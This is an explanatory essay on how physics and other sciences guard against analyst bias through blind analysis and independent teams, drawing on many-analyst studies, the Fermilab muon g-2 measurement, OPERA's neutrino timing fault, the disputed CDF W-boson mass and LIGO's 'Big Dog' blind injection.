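In a many-analyst study, the organisers give many teams the same data and question. The recent series began with *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, by Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018). Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) followed with *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, and Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) with *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis*. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) applied the design to finance in *Nonstandard Errors*. *Same Data, Different Analysts*, by Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025), studied ecologists and is the largest of the five. Other researchers have since tried the design with AI systems as the analysts.

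| Study | Teams | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silberzahn and colleagues | 29 | Do football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin? | 20 teams found a significant effect and 9 did not |
| Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues | 70 | Nine hypotheses about brain activity during gambling | On an average hypothesis, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority |
| Breznau and colleagues | 73 | Does immigration reduce public support for social policies? | About 25% of estimates were significantly negative, 17% significantly positive and 58% neither |
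| Menkveld and colleagues | 164 | Six hypotheses about trading in a futures market | Teams' estimates varied by about as much as their standard errors |
| Gould and colleagues | 174 | Do young blue tits grow less if they have more siblings? Does grass cover affect the number of eucalyptus seedlings? | Clearly less growth on average for the birds, but single estimates ranged from strongly negative to slightly positive; no clear average effect for the trees |

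A reader of just one of these analyses would not know how much the result depended on which team did it. In the red-card study, one team estimated that players with darker skin had slightly lower odds of a red card, while another estimated that their odds were almost three times as high. Each team could have published its result with an ordinary error bar, which covers chance variation in the data but not the team's choices in analyzing them. If those choices add as much uncertainty as chance does, as they roughly did in the finance study, an error bar that covers both is about 40% longer.

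A few incompetent teams do not fully explain the disagreements. Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation. Gould and colleagues asked reviewers to rate the analyses, but the ratings did little to predict how far a result was from the average. Breznau and colleagues recorded more than 100 decisions in each team's work, but these decisions and the analysts' characteristics together explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates.

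In the brain study, the teams agreed more than their conclusions suggested. No two of the 70 teams processed the data in the same way, yet for most hypotheses their maps of brain activity were fairly similar. Much of the disagreement arose when each team decided which areas counted as active and turned its map into a yes or a no. When the organisers combined the maps, they found activity in some regions where most teams had reported none, which suggests that some of the "no" answers were close calls that a single team's conclusion would not have revealed.

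Sometimes analysts disagree because they are answering different questions. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the red-card study and argued that its question was too vague. Some teams tried to measure whether referees were biased, while others only compared how many red cards the two groups of players received. When Auspurg and Brüderl fixed one meaning and kept only the analyses that fit it, the results varied much less. This is a good reason not to treat the full spread as a measure of how unreliable analysts are. But a vague question is also a problem, and a single team could easily have missed it.

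Menkveld and colleagues let their teams revise their work after receiving reviewers' comments and seeing other teams' papers, and the spread of their results fell by about half. The teams may have corrected mistakes or copied one another. The data cannot fully separate these explanations because nobody knows the right answers. For the same reason, none of these studies can measure an error that all the teams share.

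### Combining separate teams with blinding

Separate teams can reveal a mistake or show that a result depends on the analysts' choices, but they may all hope for the same answer. Klein and Roodman therefore argue that blinding prevents experimenter's bias "much more directly" than repeating the analysis does. They recommend separate analyses for finding errors, encouraging new ideas, and creating competition that gets results finished on time. They do not count such analyses as blind if each group can work out a meaningful answer on its own.

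A collaboration can easily use both safeguards. KTeV's two groups began with different secret offsets, then switched to a common one so that they could compare their results while still blind. If they had unblinded first, they would have known which analysis gave the more welcome answer and might have checked the other one more closely.

Measurements of the muon's magnetism are the best-developed example. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron and acts as a tiny magnet. Physicists describe the magnet's strength with a number called g, which would be exactly 2 if the muon did not interact with the short-lived particles that appear and vanish around it. These particles raise g slightly. If the measured increase differs from the Standard Model's prediction, the muon may be interacting with undiscovered particles.

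To measure the increase, physicists send muons around a ring in a magnetic field. The field rotates the muon's magnetic axis slightly faster than it bends the muon's path, and the difference is about 229,000 turns per second. The physicists measure this frequency from the particles produced when the muons decay. They measure the field from the frequency at which protons in a water sample turn. They then calculate the increase from the ratio of the two frequencies and some well-known constants.

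In Brookhaven's measurement, two groups each hid one of these frequencies, so neither could calculate the answer without the other. Klein and Roodman accept it as a blind analysis for this reason. The result had an error of 0.54 parts per million and was eventually about 3.5 sigma from the theoretical prediction. Physicists then built a more precise experiment at Fermilab, partly to find out whether the difference was real.

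### Eight analyses at Fermilab

In 2025, the Fermilab collaboration announced its final result in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (parts per billion). *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the teams reached it.

The collaboration hid the muon frequency twice. The detectors' clock nominally ran at 40 MHz, but three people who were not authors on the paper set it to a secret value between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz. This made every frequency the analysts measured wrong by an unknown amount, within a range of 50 parts per million, which is about 400 times as wide as the final error. Each of five teams also added its own secret offset in software.

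The five teams ran eight complete analyses, using four ways of reconstructing the decay particles from the detector signals. Three of these identified individual particles. The fourth added up all the energy in the detectors, which is less precise but avoids the problem of telling two particles apart when they arrive almost together. The teams also used different formulas for the wobbling of the muon beam. Ignoring part of the wobble would shift the result by up to 0.8 parts per million in some of the data.

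After colleagues reviewed the analyses, the teams switched to a common software offset while the clock remained secret. They then swapped data and changed one team's procedure step by step into another's to find out where any differences came from. They found that one group had let a reference frequency vary in its main fit when it should have been fixed. Correcting this changed the group's result by only a few parts per billion. Two other teams compared their magnetic field analyses in a similar way and agreed to about 4 parts per billion.

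The final muon frequency is a simple average of seven of the eight analyses. In the largest part of the data, their results scattered by about 35 parts per billion, although each had a statistical error of about 180. They agreed so closely because they used almost the same particles. A scatter that small implies a correlation of roughly 0.96 between their statistical errors, so the seven analyses carry about as much statistical information as 1.03 independent ones. Averaging them therefore barely reduced the statistical error. The separate teams were useful because they found a mistake and showed that different methods of reconstruction and fitting gave nearly the same answer.

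All the teams had missed other problems in the earlier rounds of data. The analysts had noticed a small, slow drift they could not explain, and had allowed for it in their stated error. They later traced much of it to the detectors' power supplies. Each particle that hit a detector briefly weakened its response to the next one, which had biased the muon frequency by 40 to 60 parts per billion. The collaboration also improved its estimate of a magnetic disturbance and found a wrong sign in one of its corrections. Together, the changes moved the first published result by 50 parts per billion and the second by 98, about half of the second result's stated error.

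The collaboration fixed these corrections before it unblinded the final batch of data. It could see which way they moved the two earlier results, but not whether they brought them closer to the result from the final batch. The corrected second result and the new result differed by 8 parts per billion. Given their uncertainties, they would typically differ by more than 200, so the match was partly luck, but nobody could have tuned the corrections to produce it.

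Fermilab's combined value for (g − 2)/2 is 0.001165920705, with an error of 127 parts per billion, and it agrees with Brookhaven's. The two experiments had different muon beams and detectors, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between Fermilab's own teams. But Fermilab reused Brookhaven's ring magnet and basic method. A planned experiment at J-PARC in Japan will use lower-energy muons and a much smaller ring, so it would also test the method. Its first phase should have an error of about 400 parts per billion.

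The measurement held up, but the theoretical prediction changed. The 2020 prediction relied on data from collisions between electrons and their antiparticles, and newer collision data disagree with the older data. In 2025, theorists replaced the disputed part with large computer calculations, and their new prediction agrees with the measured value. They still have to explain why the two approaches differ. If the error was in the older prediction, separate teams measuring the muon could not have found it.

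## Which errors get past both safeguards?

The Fermilab teams that measured the muon's magnetism worked blind and separately, but all of them missed the power-supply fault until after their second publication. Neither safeguard was designed to find such a fault. Klein and Roodman write that blind analyses solve "one and only one problem", experimenter's bias. They say this does not include deliberate bias or faults in the instrument or technique. Separate teams can reveal other errors, those that one team makes and another does not.

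The table covers ten kinds of error. It assumes that the separate teams analyse the same data, as they usually do within one collaboration.

| Error | Does blinding prevent it? | Do separate teams reveal it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning to chance fluctuations | Yes | Partly | Analysts cannot tune to data they have not seen, but two teams that can see the data may tune to the same fluctuation |
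| Stopping bias | Yes, until unblinding | Partly | Two teams may both stop at the answer they expect |
| Coding mistakes | No | Usually | Separate programs share few bugs, except where the task itself is hard |
| One group's habits | No | Yes | Another group has different habits |
| Shared calibration or simulation faults | No | No | Every team starts from the same wrong numbers |
| Wrong theory behind a correction | No | Rarely | Teams usually take the correction from the same theorists |
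| Choices made before blinding began | No | Only if each team makes them afresh | The choices are already part of the data or the method |
| Leaks | No | Partly | A leak ends the blinding, but if each team has its own secret offset, it affects only one team |
| Deliberate fraud | No | Sometimes | A second team can expose a faked analysis but not faked data |
| Selective publication | Only if the team promises in advance to publish | No | Nobody can compare results that never appear |

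Stopping bias can get past a second team, even though checking a colleague's result seems like the natural cure for it. Oser raises the possibility that one analysis is wrong and the second team considers itself finished as soon as it gets the same answer. Their agreement then makes the wrong result look stronger.

Some errors happen before either safeguard applies. Klein and Roodman's list of possible sources of bias includes the electronic selection of which collisions to store. If the electronics discard the interesting events, no later analysis can recover them, however many teams take part.

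Leaks are harder to judge. Klein and Roodman thought experiments usually did not need to hide the screens on which physicists watch events arrive, because single events reveal nothing about the result. They made an exception for searches for unusual events. A hidden offset can leak less obviously if the program adds the same number to every data set. An analyst can then run the program on old data with a published answer and subtract that answer to find the offset.

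Selective publication can mislead readers even if every analysis is sound. Oser imagines 200 researchers who each test a useless drug and would publish only a result that chance produces once in 1,000 tries. Even if all 200 work blind, the probability that at least one gets such a result is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Medical journals now require researchers to register a trial before it starts, so that others can see which results are missing. Oser's definition of blind analysis includes a promise to publish, which serves the same purpose for a single team.

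### OPERA's faster-than-light neutrinos

In September 2011, physicists reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. They had used OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, to time neutrinos that CERN sent through 730 km of rock. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to travel that far, and the neutrinos appeared to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner, as if the detector were 18 metres closer. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported a significance of 6 sigma.

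CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target in pulses 10.5 microseconds long. Any proton in a pulse could have produced a given neutrino, so the team could not time individual neutrinos. It compared the arrival times of 16,111 events with the combined shape of the proton pulses to find the time shift that made the two match best.

This analysis was blind. The team deliberately used its 2006 timing settings, which left out several delays it had since measured, so the neutrinos appeared to arrive an implausible 1,048.5 nanoseconds early. Only after calibrating the whole timing chain did the team apply the corrections, which totalled 987.8 nanoseconds and left the neutrinos 60.7 nanoseconds early. A random offset would have been safer, because team members were measuring the corrections themselves and could have added them up to work out the result in advance. But if they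 had steered the result, they would presumably have steered it towards zero, the value that almost every physicist expected.

The team also found about the same result by day and by night, in different seasons, and at high and low neutrino energies. When the team added a known time shift to simulated data, the analysis recovered it to within 0.3 nanoseconds. Swiss and German metrology institutes had each checked the link between the clocks at CERN and Gran Sasso.

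The main fault was in the last stretch of the timing chain, where a receiver above ground sent a time signal down an 8.3 km optical fibre to OPERA's master clock. The team had measured the delay in 2006 and 2007, using two techniques that agreed to about a nanosecond. When it repeated the measurement in December 2011, the delay was 73.2 nanoseconds longer. In the final version of the paper, Adam and colleagues trace the difference to an optical cable that was not properly connected. Less light got through, so the electronics took longer to register each signal. This delayed the clock, which made every neutrino seem to arrive early.

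The team found a second fault in the clock, which ticked too fast by 0.124 parts per million. The detector reset its counters every 0.6 seconds, and the error grew to 74 nanoseconds before each reset. This made neutrinos seem late, which partly cancelled the effect of the cable.

The reanalysis corrected both faults and excluded about 5% of the events, whose timing depended on a suspicious early signal. In the remaining data, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical error of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic error of about 8, so the result agrees with the speed of light.

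If the team had only wanted to get rid of the anomaly, it could have stopped after correcting for the cable. Subtracting 73.2 from 60.7 gives −12.5 nanoseconds, which is compatible with zero given a total error of about 10. The team also corrected the clock, although that moved the result back towards an early arrival.

Blinding could not have prevented either fault, and separate teams would have read the same wrong times from the same data. The physicists found the faults because hardly anyone could believe the result. A similar error in a quantity with no firm prediction might have gone unnoticed. To depend less on surprise, Oser suggests that analysts list every check they would make if the answer turned out to be absurd, and make those checks while the answer is still hidden. For OPERA, that list would probably have included remeasuring the fibre, since it was last measured in 2007 and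 the neutrino data were from 2009 to 2011.

### The mass of the W boson

OPERA's physicists found their mistake within months. One measurement of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, disagrees with all the others, and nobody has found out why.

In 2022, physicists on CDF, a detector at Fermilab's Tevatron collider, published a measurement of the W boson's mass. They had kept the value hidden from themselves until they had scrutinised the method. *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CDF II detector*, by Aaltonen, Amerio and colleagues, reported 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV from about 4 million W bosons. The Standard Model predicts 80,357 ± 6 MeV, nearly 7 sigma lower. An average of earlier measurements was 80,385 ± 15 MeV, so the physicists had not drifted towards either value they might have expected.

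The measurement is difficult because the W boson decays into an electron or a muon and a neutrino, and the neutrino escapes. The physicists infer the neutrino's momentum at right angles to the beam from the momentum that is missing in the event. They then calculate a partial mass, called the transverse mass:

m = √(2 × p × q × (1 − cos φ)).

Here p and q are the sideways momenta of the charged particle and the neutrino, and φ is the angle between them. The physicists can learn little about the W boson's mass from one event, so they simulate the whole distribution for many possible masses and choose the mass whose simulated distribution best fits the data. They therefore rely on simulations of the detector and of how quarks move inside protons.

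An error of one part in a thousand in the measured momenta would be enough to explain the gap between CDF's value and the prediction. To test for such an error, the CDF physicists calibrated their momentum scale with other particles and used it to measure the well-known mass of the Z boson. They hid the result behind a random offset of up to 50 MeV in either direction. Once they removed the offset, the result was 91,192 MeV, within about 5 MeV of the established value. A simple error in the muon momentum scale is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test would not expose a flaw in the simulation that affects W bosons and not Z bosons.

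Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar (2026), in *Mass and Width of the W Boson*, compare all the precise measurements as of May 2026.

| Measurement | Collider | W mass (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| LEP experiments combined | LEP (electrons and positrons) | 80,376 ± 33 |
| D0 | Tevatron (protons and antiprotons) | 80,383 ± 23 |
| LHCb | Large Hadron Collider (protons) | 80,354 ± 32 |
| ATLAS | Large Hadron Collider (protons) | 80,366.5 ± 15.9 |
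| CMS | Large Hadron Collider (protons) | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 |
| World average, without CDF | | 80,362.5 ± 7.7 |
| CDF | Tevatron (protons and antiprotons) | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 |

A working group with experts from CDF and competing experiments adjusted the collider results to use the same theory and description of the proton, but the results still disagreed. If all the stated errors were right, measurements including CDF's would disagree at least this much only 0.06% of the time. The corresponding figure without CDF is 96.9%, so the group left CDF out of the world average.

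According to CERN Courier's *W mass snaps back*, the CDF result prompted ATLAS to reanalyze the data from its 2017 measurement with newer information about the proton and a new fit. The value barely moved, but the error shrank from 19 to 16 MeV. Since the physicists already knew their earlier answer, this is a weaker test than a new measurement. CMS made a new measurement, reported in *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (Nature, April 2026). Its error is almost as small as CDF's, and the CMS and CDF values differ by more than 5 sigma if their errors are unrelated.

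The title of Fermilab's *New results from the CMS experiment put W boson mass mystery to rest* overstates the result. The CMS result makes it much less likely that the W boson is as heavy as CDF found, but it does not explain CDF's value. Grünewald and colleagues do not name a cause either.

In 2012, CDF published a W boson mass of 80,387 ± 19 MeV from the first quarter of its data. Later improvements to the analysis raised that value by 13.5 MeV, to 80,400.5 MeV. The full data set gives a value 33 MeV higher than that. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 11 MeV between a quarter of the data and the whole. The rest could be an unusual fluctuation, a remaining difference between the two analyses, or a change in the detector over the years.

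The other experiments could also share an error. All the measurements from proton colliders depend on models of the proton, and everyone knew the Standard Model's prediction. The five results without CDF agree slightly too well, with a closeness that happens only about 3% of the time. But a shared error would have to affect three colliders and several methods in nearly the same way, which is harder to believe than an undiscovered problem in one experiment.

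### The pentaquark and other vanishing discoveries

Separate groups have sometimes agreed on a false discovery that blinding would probably have prevented. In 2003, physicists at LEPS, an experiment in Japan, reported a peak in a mass plot that looked like a pentaquark, a particle made of four quarks and an antiquark. Physicists using CLAS, a detector at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, reported a similar peak, and so did several other groups. CLAS then collected far more data in dedicated experiments, and by 2005 the peak was gone. The pentaquarks that physicists found at CERN in 2015 are different, much heavier particles.

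Harrison cites the LEPS and CLAS results to argue for blinding. After the first report, other groups knew which mass to look at and could watch the peak while they chose their cuts. If they had fixed the cuts before seeing the peak, a chance fluctuation would have been unlikely to lead to a claimed discovery. This is a judgement rather than a tested result, because the later CLAS experiments had much more data and the benefit of hindsight.

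Oser describes a group that did change its procedure. In 1981, William Fairbank and his colleagues reported that small niobium spheres levitated in a magnetic field sometimes carried one third of an electron's charge. Quarks have such charges, but physicists believe that quarks never occur alone. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested adding a secret random number to each measurement, so that nobody could favour the values they hoped for. When the group tried this on new data and then subtracted the random numbers, the charges no longer clustered at thirds.

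Separate experiments can even produce a false pattern together. In the 1980s, many groups reported high-energy gamma rays from Cygnus X-3, a pair of stars. Each signal was weak, typically 3 or 4 sigma, but together the results followed a smooth curve from low to high energies, as those from a real source might. Later groups with far more sensitive detectors and blind analyses found no signal. Oser thinks the earlier groups had kept adjusting their analyses until a signal appeared. Each would then have reported a signal close to the weakest its detector could pick up, and that limit follows the same kind of curve. As with CLAS, the correction was partly due to better detectors.

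### What catches the errors that remain

A new measurement can reveal an error only in the parts of the experiment that it replaces. In autumn 2011, OPERA's physicists suspected that the long proton pulses had misled them, so CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, which let the team match each neutrino to its pulse. *Neutrino Finding Is Repeated in Second Experiment, Opera Scientists Say*, in The New York Times, reported that the neutrinos still arrived about 62 nanoseconds early. The test ruled out the pulses as the cause, but it used the same cable and clock. With the timing corrected, the test's 20 neutrinos arrived 1.9 ± 3.7 nanoseconds late.

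LVD, another detector about 160 metres from OPERA, gave a better check because it had its own timing system. Muons from cosmic rays sometimes cross the mountain almost horizontally and pass through both detectors. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up using high energy horizontal muons* (2012) compares the times that the two detectors recorded for 306 such muons between 2007 and 2012. From August 2008 to December 2011, OPERA's times were off by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds compared with the rest of the period. This shift matched the size of the cable fault and showed that the fault had been present throughout the neutrino measurement. Nobody had recorded these muons to test the speed of neutrinos, so hopes about that result could not have influenced the data.

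When physicists suspect an error in a theory or a calibration, they need a method that does not depend on it. LEP collided electrons with positrons, so its measurement of the W boson's mass does not rely on a model of the proton. But the most independent method is often not the most precise, and LEP's uncertainty of 33 MeV is too large to settle the dispute with CDF. CMS changed a smaller part of the method. Unlike earlier measurements at proton colliders, its measurement did not use the Z boson's mass for calibration (Physics World, 2026).

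Outsiders with access to the data can look for mistakes in the analysis, as several groups did with the image of M87. Oser does not accept open data as a substitute for blinding, because a whole field can share the same expectation. Any fault in the recorded data also affects outsiders' analyses. Anyone who had downloaded OPERA's neutrino times in 2011 would have found the same early arrival of 60 nanoseconds. The muon comparison exposed the timing fault because it combined the records of two experiments.

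Access to a collaboration's data, calibrations and software matters most when nobody can repeat the experiment. The Tevatron shut down in 2011, so physicists cannot record new collisions with CDF. If CDF's measurement of the W boson's mass is wrong, they will have to find the reason in what the collaboration has kept.

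## What do these safeguards cost, and what shows that they work?

Both safeguards take time and people, and neither would have caught OPERA's badly connected cable. Whether they are worth having depends on how often they prevent an error and how much they slow the work.

### The price of not looking

Klein and Roodman write that the usual objections to blind analysis are that it delays results, makes parts of the work harder, and could hide something unexpected that a full look at the data would reveal. They consider the last objection serious and give the example of the pion decay that Burton Richter could have seen on the first day if he had not trusted an earlier limit.

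The story is weaker evidence against blinding than it first appears. Richter told it to Klein and Roodman privately, and nothing in it suggests that he had hidden any data from himself. An earlier limit misled him, and he found the signal as soon as he looked for it. But a team with a hidden signal box could not have looked for the signal, even if someone had doubted the limit.

Klein and Roodman suggest opening a random part of the data. If a decay is a hundred times more common than anyone thought possible, 1% of the data will contain as many real decays as the team could have hoped to find in all of it. The team may then have to leave the opened data out of its result. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how LIGO used about 10% of its 2009–2010 data for tuning and excluded those data from its limits on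 how often black holes and neutron stars merge. The loss of observing time made the limits roughly a tenth weaker.

Blinding can also postpone checks. KTeV's physicists could check the decays into charged pions and those into neutral pions separately against their simulation, but they could not combine the two without revealing the answer. Klein and Roodman say this did no harm because KTeV had kept the two halves of the analysis almost completely separate. In an experiment where the parts of the analysis depend more on each other, a problem could stay hidden until unblinding, and the team would then have to fix it after seeing the answer.

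Some searches cannot be fully blind. Klein and Roodman doubt that any blind technique works when people select signals or reject background by inspecting events one at a time. LIGO's physicists inspect candidates by hand when they search for short bursts of unknown shape or for the steady waves a spinning neutron star might emit, and Weinstein admits that neither search is truly blind. The detectors can change within hours as people work on them, so the physicists keep discovering new kinds of false signal. Weinstein warns that an unblinded search invites subtle bias, but he also thinks strict blinding can be dangerous when a team does not yet understand its instrument.

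The main drawback of separate teams is the extra labour. Combining Fermilab's eight muon analyses gave a result barely more precise than one analysis alone, so the benefit of the extra work was the chance to find mistakes, and the collaboration found a small one.

Klein and Roodman say that blinding slowed the experiments they review only because analysts checked their work more carefully before unblinding. Much of that checking would be worth doing anyway. But they advocate blinding, describe successful cases, and do not compare how long blind and open analyses took. Symmetry reports that blind analyses take longer and are harder to design, and that time spent on fake data can feel wasted.

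### The Big Dog

In an injection test, researchers add a known artificial signal to see whether the analysis recovers it. LIGO's physicists did this by pushing on a detector's mirror with magnets, so the signal passed through the whole instrument much as a real gravitational wave would. In a blind injection, only a few people knew about the signal, and the collaboration once spent six months analyzing one.

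Earlier tests in 2007 had gone only partly to plan. One fake signal was a short burst on 22 September, according to *Gravitational-Wave Detection using Multivariate Analysis* (2013). The sociologist Harry Collins watched physicists argue about this "Equinox Event" for 18 months and used it in *Gravity's Ghost* (2011) to study how they decide what counts as a discovery.

Another fake signal imitated the merger of two objects with 1.1 and 5.1 times the mass of the Sun. It arrived while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the Livingston detector, so a rule for discarding noisy data removed it from the main list of candidates. The physicists had planned to search the discarded periods as well, but they learned that the signal was fake before doing so. In *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), they wrote that they would probably have pursued the candidate anyway,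 but this was a judgment in hindsight, which a blind test is supposed to make unnecessary.

In autumn 2009, LIGO and its European partner Virgo agreed to again run a test in which fake signals might be secretly added to their data. Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, two of the LIGO physicists who were fooled, describe the test in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*. About five people could decide whether to add any signals, and even much of the top management did not know what they had done. The injectors left a record in data channels that everyone else promised not to open.

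An alert woke Kanner at 2:40 a.m. on 16 September 2010. The data showed a loud "chirp", a signal that rises in pitch as two black holes or neutron stars spiral together. The physicists all knew it might be fake, but nine people discussed it on a call for half an hour and then used robotic telescopes to look for a flash of light. The physicists called the signal the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major.

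The physicists spent the next six months checking the instruments, estimating the masses of the two objects and writing a discovery paper. They also had to work out how often noise alone would produce such a match between the detectors. As in the 2003 search, they counted accidental matches in time-shifted data. With 100 shifts, they could establish only that a match this strong would occur less than once in 23 years. They then tried every possible shift in steps of five seconds on four months of data, equivalent to 200,000 years of observing. Abadie and colleagues report that five accidental matches were at least as strong as the Big Dog, or one in 40,000 years. The search had covered six categories of event, any of which could have produced a false alarm, so the final rate was about one in 7,000 years. For the amount of data searched, the probability of a false alarm was 7 in 100,000, or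 about 3.8 sigma.

All five accidental matches paired the Big Dog's signal at Hanford with noise at Livingston. When the physicists left out the eight seconds around the event, no match was as strong. They kept the five in their estimate, which weakened their claim. So the question that Weinstein could not answer about the first real wave had already come up in the rehearsal.

Since 3.8 sigma is short of the 5 sigma that particle physicists require, some members wanted to claim only "evidence", while others wanted to make a stronger claim. Some wanted to wait for a second event. After long arguments over every word, the paper's title began "Evidence for the Direct Detection".

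On 14 March 2011, about 300 physicists met in Arcadia, California, and another hundred joined by video. According to LIGO's own account, they voted unanimously to announce the discovery. They opened the champagne, and then Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, opened an envelope he had carried for more than six months and told them that the signal was fake.

The injectors had made mistakes too. Their old software used an outdated model of the waves and the wrong sign for one detector. These bugs led the analysts to mistake a neutron star and a black hole for two black holes, and to place them in the wrong part of the sky. Once the analysts allowed for both bugs, their methods gave the right values.

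The test showed that LIGO's programs could find a strong signal of an expected kind, and that hundreds of physicists could agree on when to claim one. Kanner and Weinstein value the agreement most, because before 2011 it was not clear that any amount of evidence would be enough to produce it. They also believe that the possibility of a fake made people fairer, because sceptics had to treat the signal as if it were real and enthusiasts had to remember that it might not be. This is the impression of two participants, and nobody ran the same exercise without the possibility of a fake for comparison. The test also could not show whether the collaboration would have rejected a false alarm, because there was a signal to find.

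### Why LIGO stopped

When the first real gravitational wave arrived in September 2015, LIGO physicists reused the checklist from 2010 and adapted the review committee. Kanner and Weinstein remember a surprising calm. But the physicists also had to make sure that the signal was not another drill. According to a LIGO technical note, many, if not all, of the scientists who knew about it first assumed it was fake.

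A member of the 2010 injection team told them that nobody was injecting signals, because the detectors were still in a trial period. They checked the secret channel anyway, and then dozens of others in case a disgruntled former colleague had planted the signal. The official run was due to start four days after the wave arrived. Nautilus explains that if the wave had come during the run, an injection team might have been at work and sworn to secrecy.

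In the end, LIGO made no blind injections in that run. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) adds that none were planned for future runs, but gives no reason. Real signals had begun to arrive by then, so a secret fake signal would have taken time from analysts and telescopes that had real events to study. LIGO kept the injections that analysts know about. After a detection, it injects similar signals to check that its programs recover them. This tests the instrument and the software but not the analysts' judgement. Dark matter physicists, who still have no confirmed signal, continue to use secret fake signals in LUX-ZEPLIN.

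One of LIGO's old fake signals caused trouble as late as 2026. *GW070605* (Fong, Cannon and colleagues, 2026) searched LIGO's data from 2005 to 2010 with a modern program and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. Noise would produce such a strong candidate only about once in a billion years. The original searches had missed it because they needed data from two detectors, and only Livingston was running at the time.

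The group had excluded every injection on the public list and had checked LIGO's internal records for others. But a spike of noise at almost the exact moment of the merger made them suspicious. They found the signal in the control channel for one of Livingston's mirrors, a channel LIGO had used for blind injections. That channel is not public, so an outsider who made the same search could have announced a discovery with no way to find out that it was fake.

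### What physics can show

The case that blinding prevents bias rests mainly on reasoning. No experiment is needed to know that the student in Oser's simulation could not have tuned his cuts to fluctuations he could not see. But a simulation cannot show how often real physicists tune their cuts this way, or how much their hopes affect a result.

One could test whether blinding works by comparing measurements from before and after it became common. If blinding removes bias towards earlier results, blind measurements should scatter around the previous average as widely as their stated errors imply, unless that average is wrong. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Klein and Roodman tested old measurements but did not separate blind ones from open ones. A fair comparison would also be difficult, because detectors and methods of estimating errors improved over the same years.

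Klein and Roodman also mention a combined fit to solar neutrino data, with a chi-squared of 70.2 for 81 degrees of freedom, that people cite as possible evidence of bias. Chance alone produces a fit at least that close about one time in five, so the result gives little reason to suspect bias.

Individual cases are more suggestive. William Fairbank's group came closest to a before-and-after test, because its evidence for fractional charges disappeared once the group analyzed its data blind. But this is one group, and its new data may have differed in other ways. KTeV and CDF both published blind results well away from what most physicists expected, but they might have done so without blinding, and CDF's value may be wrong.

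The historical evidence is better for separate teams than for blinding, because a mistake that one team finds in another's work usually leaves a record. Fermilab's physicists can say which group made the mistake they found and how much it changed that group's result. Nobody can identify a bias that blinding prevented, so Golub's doubt that bias has distorted much of physics is hard to confirm or refute.

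### Blinding outside physics

In a 2015 *Nature* essay, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Saul Perlmutter and the social psychologist Robert MacCoun urged biologists, psychologists and social scientists to adopt blind analysis, which was already common in parts of physics (Stanford News, 2015). Several social scientists had recently been caught manipulating data, but PsyPost's *Blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research* describes unintended bias as a more common problem that often makes findings impossible to repeat.

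MacCoun saw the problem of unrepeatable results as a good opportunity to improve scientists' tools. *How Scientists Fool Themselves* compares the situation to the mid-twentieth century, when researchers adopted double-blind trials after realising that experimenters and subjects were unconsciously acting as expected.

MacCoun and Perlmutter extend the argument for blind analysis from physics to other fields, and the many-analyst studies give some support for this. They show that social scientists and biologists can also analyse the same data in many defensible ways, so analysts who can see the result have many opportunities to favour one answer. The studies did not measure how often analysts do so.

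Blinding a table of survey answers is fairly simple. Suppose the table shows how religious each person is and how satisfied they are with life. A colleague shuffles the satisfaction scores among the people in the table. The analyst can still find missing answers and impossible values and decide how to handle them, but can't see whether religiousness and satisfaction are linked. Once the analyst has settled on a method, the colleague restores the original order.

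The shuffle also hides patterns the analyst may need to see. For example, if satisfaction rises with religiousness only up to a point, the analyst won't discover that a straight line is the wrong model until after unblinding. *Flexible Yet Fair*, which argues for blinding in psychology, notes that the method needs at least two people, one to blind the data and one to plan the analysis. A researcher working alone would have to find a partner, and may already have seen the answer while collecting the data. Blinding also cannot settle disputes over what a vague question means, which accounted for much of the disagreement in the red-card study.

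Psychologists more often use preregistration, in which they file an analysis plan before they see the data. If the data turn out to need a different method, they have to depart from the plan, and the study no longer counts as a strict test of the hypothesis. With blinded data, they can adapt the method to the data before they commit to an analysis.

Researchers compared preregistration with blind analysis in an experiment with 120 teams, which all used the same data to study whether religious people have greater well-being. *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being* describes this question as one of the most researched in the psychology of religion, and still disputed. Sixty-one teams preregistered their analysis, and the other 59 developed theirs on an altered version of the data.

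In *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023) report a Bayes factor of 71.4 in favour of the hypothesis that blinded teams departed from their plans less. This means that the observations were 71.4 times as likely under that hypothesis as under its rival. The blinded teams that did depart from their plans also changed fewer things.

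The researchers had expected blinding to save time, but by the teams' own reports the two methods took about equally long (a Bayes factor of 13.2 in favour of no difference). They could not tell whether blinding felt like less effort, and had only moderate evidence about whether it was less frustrating.

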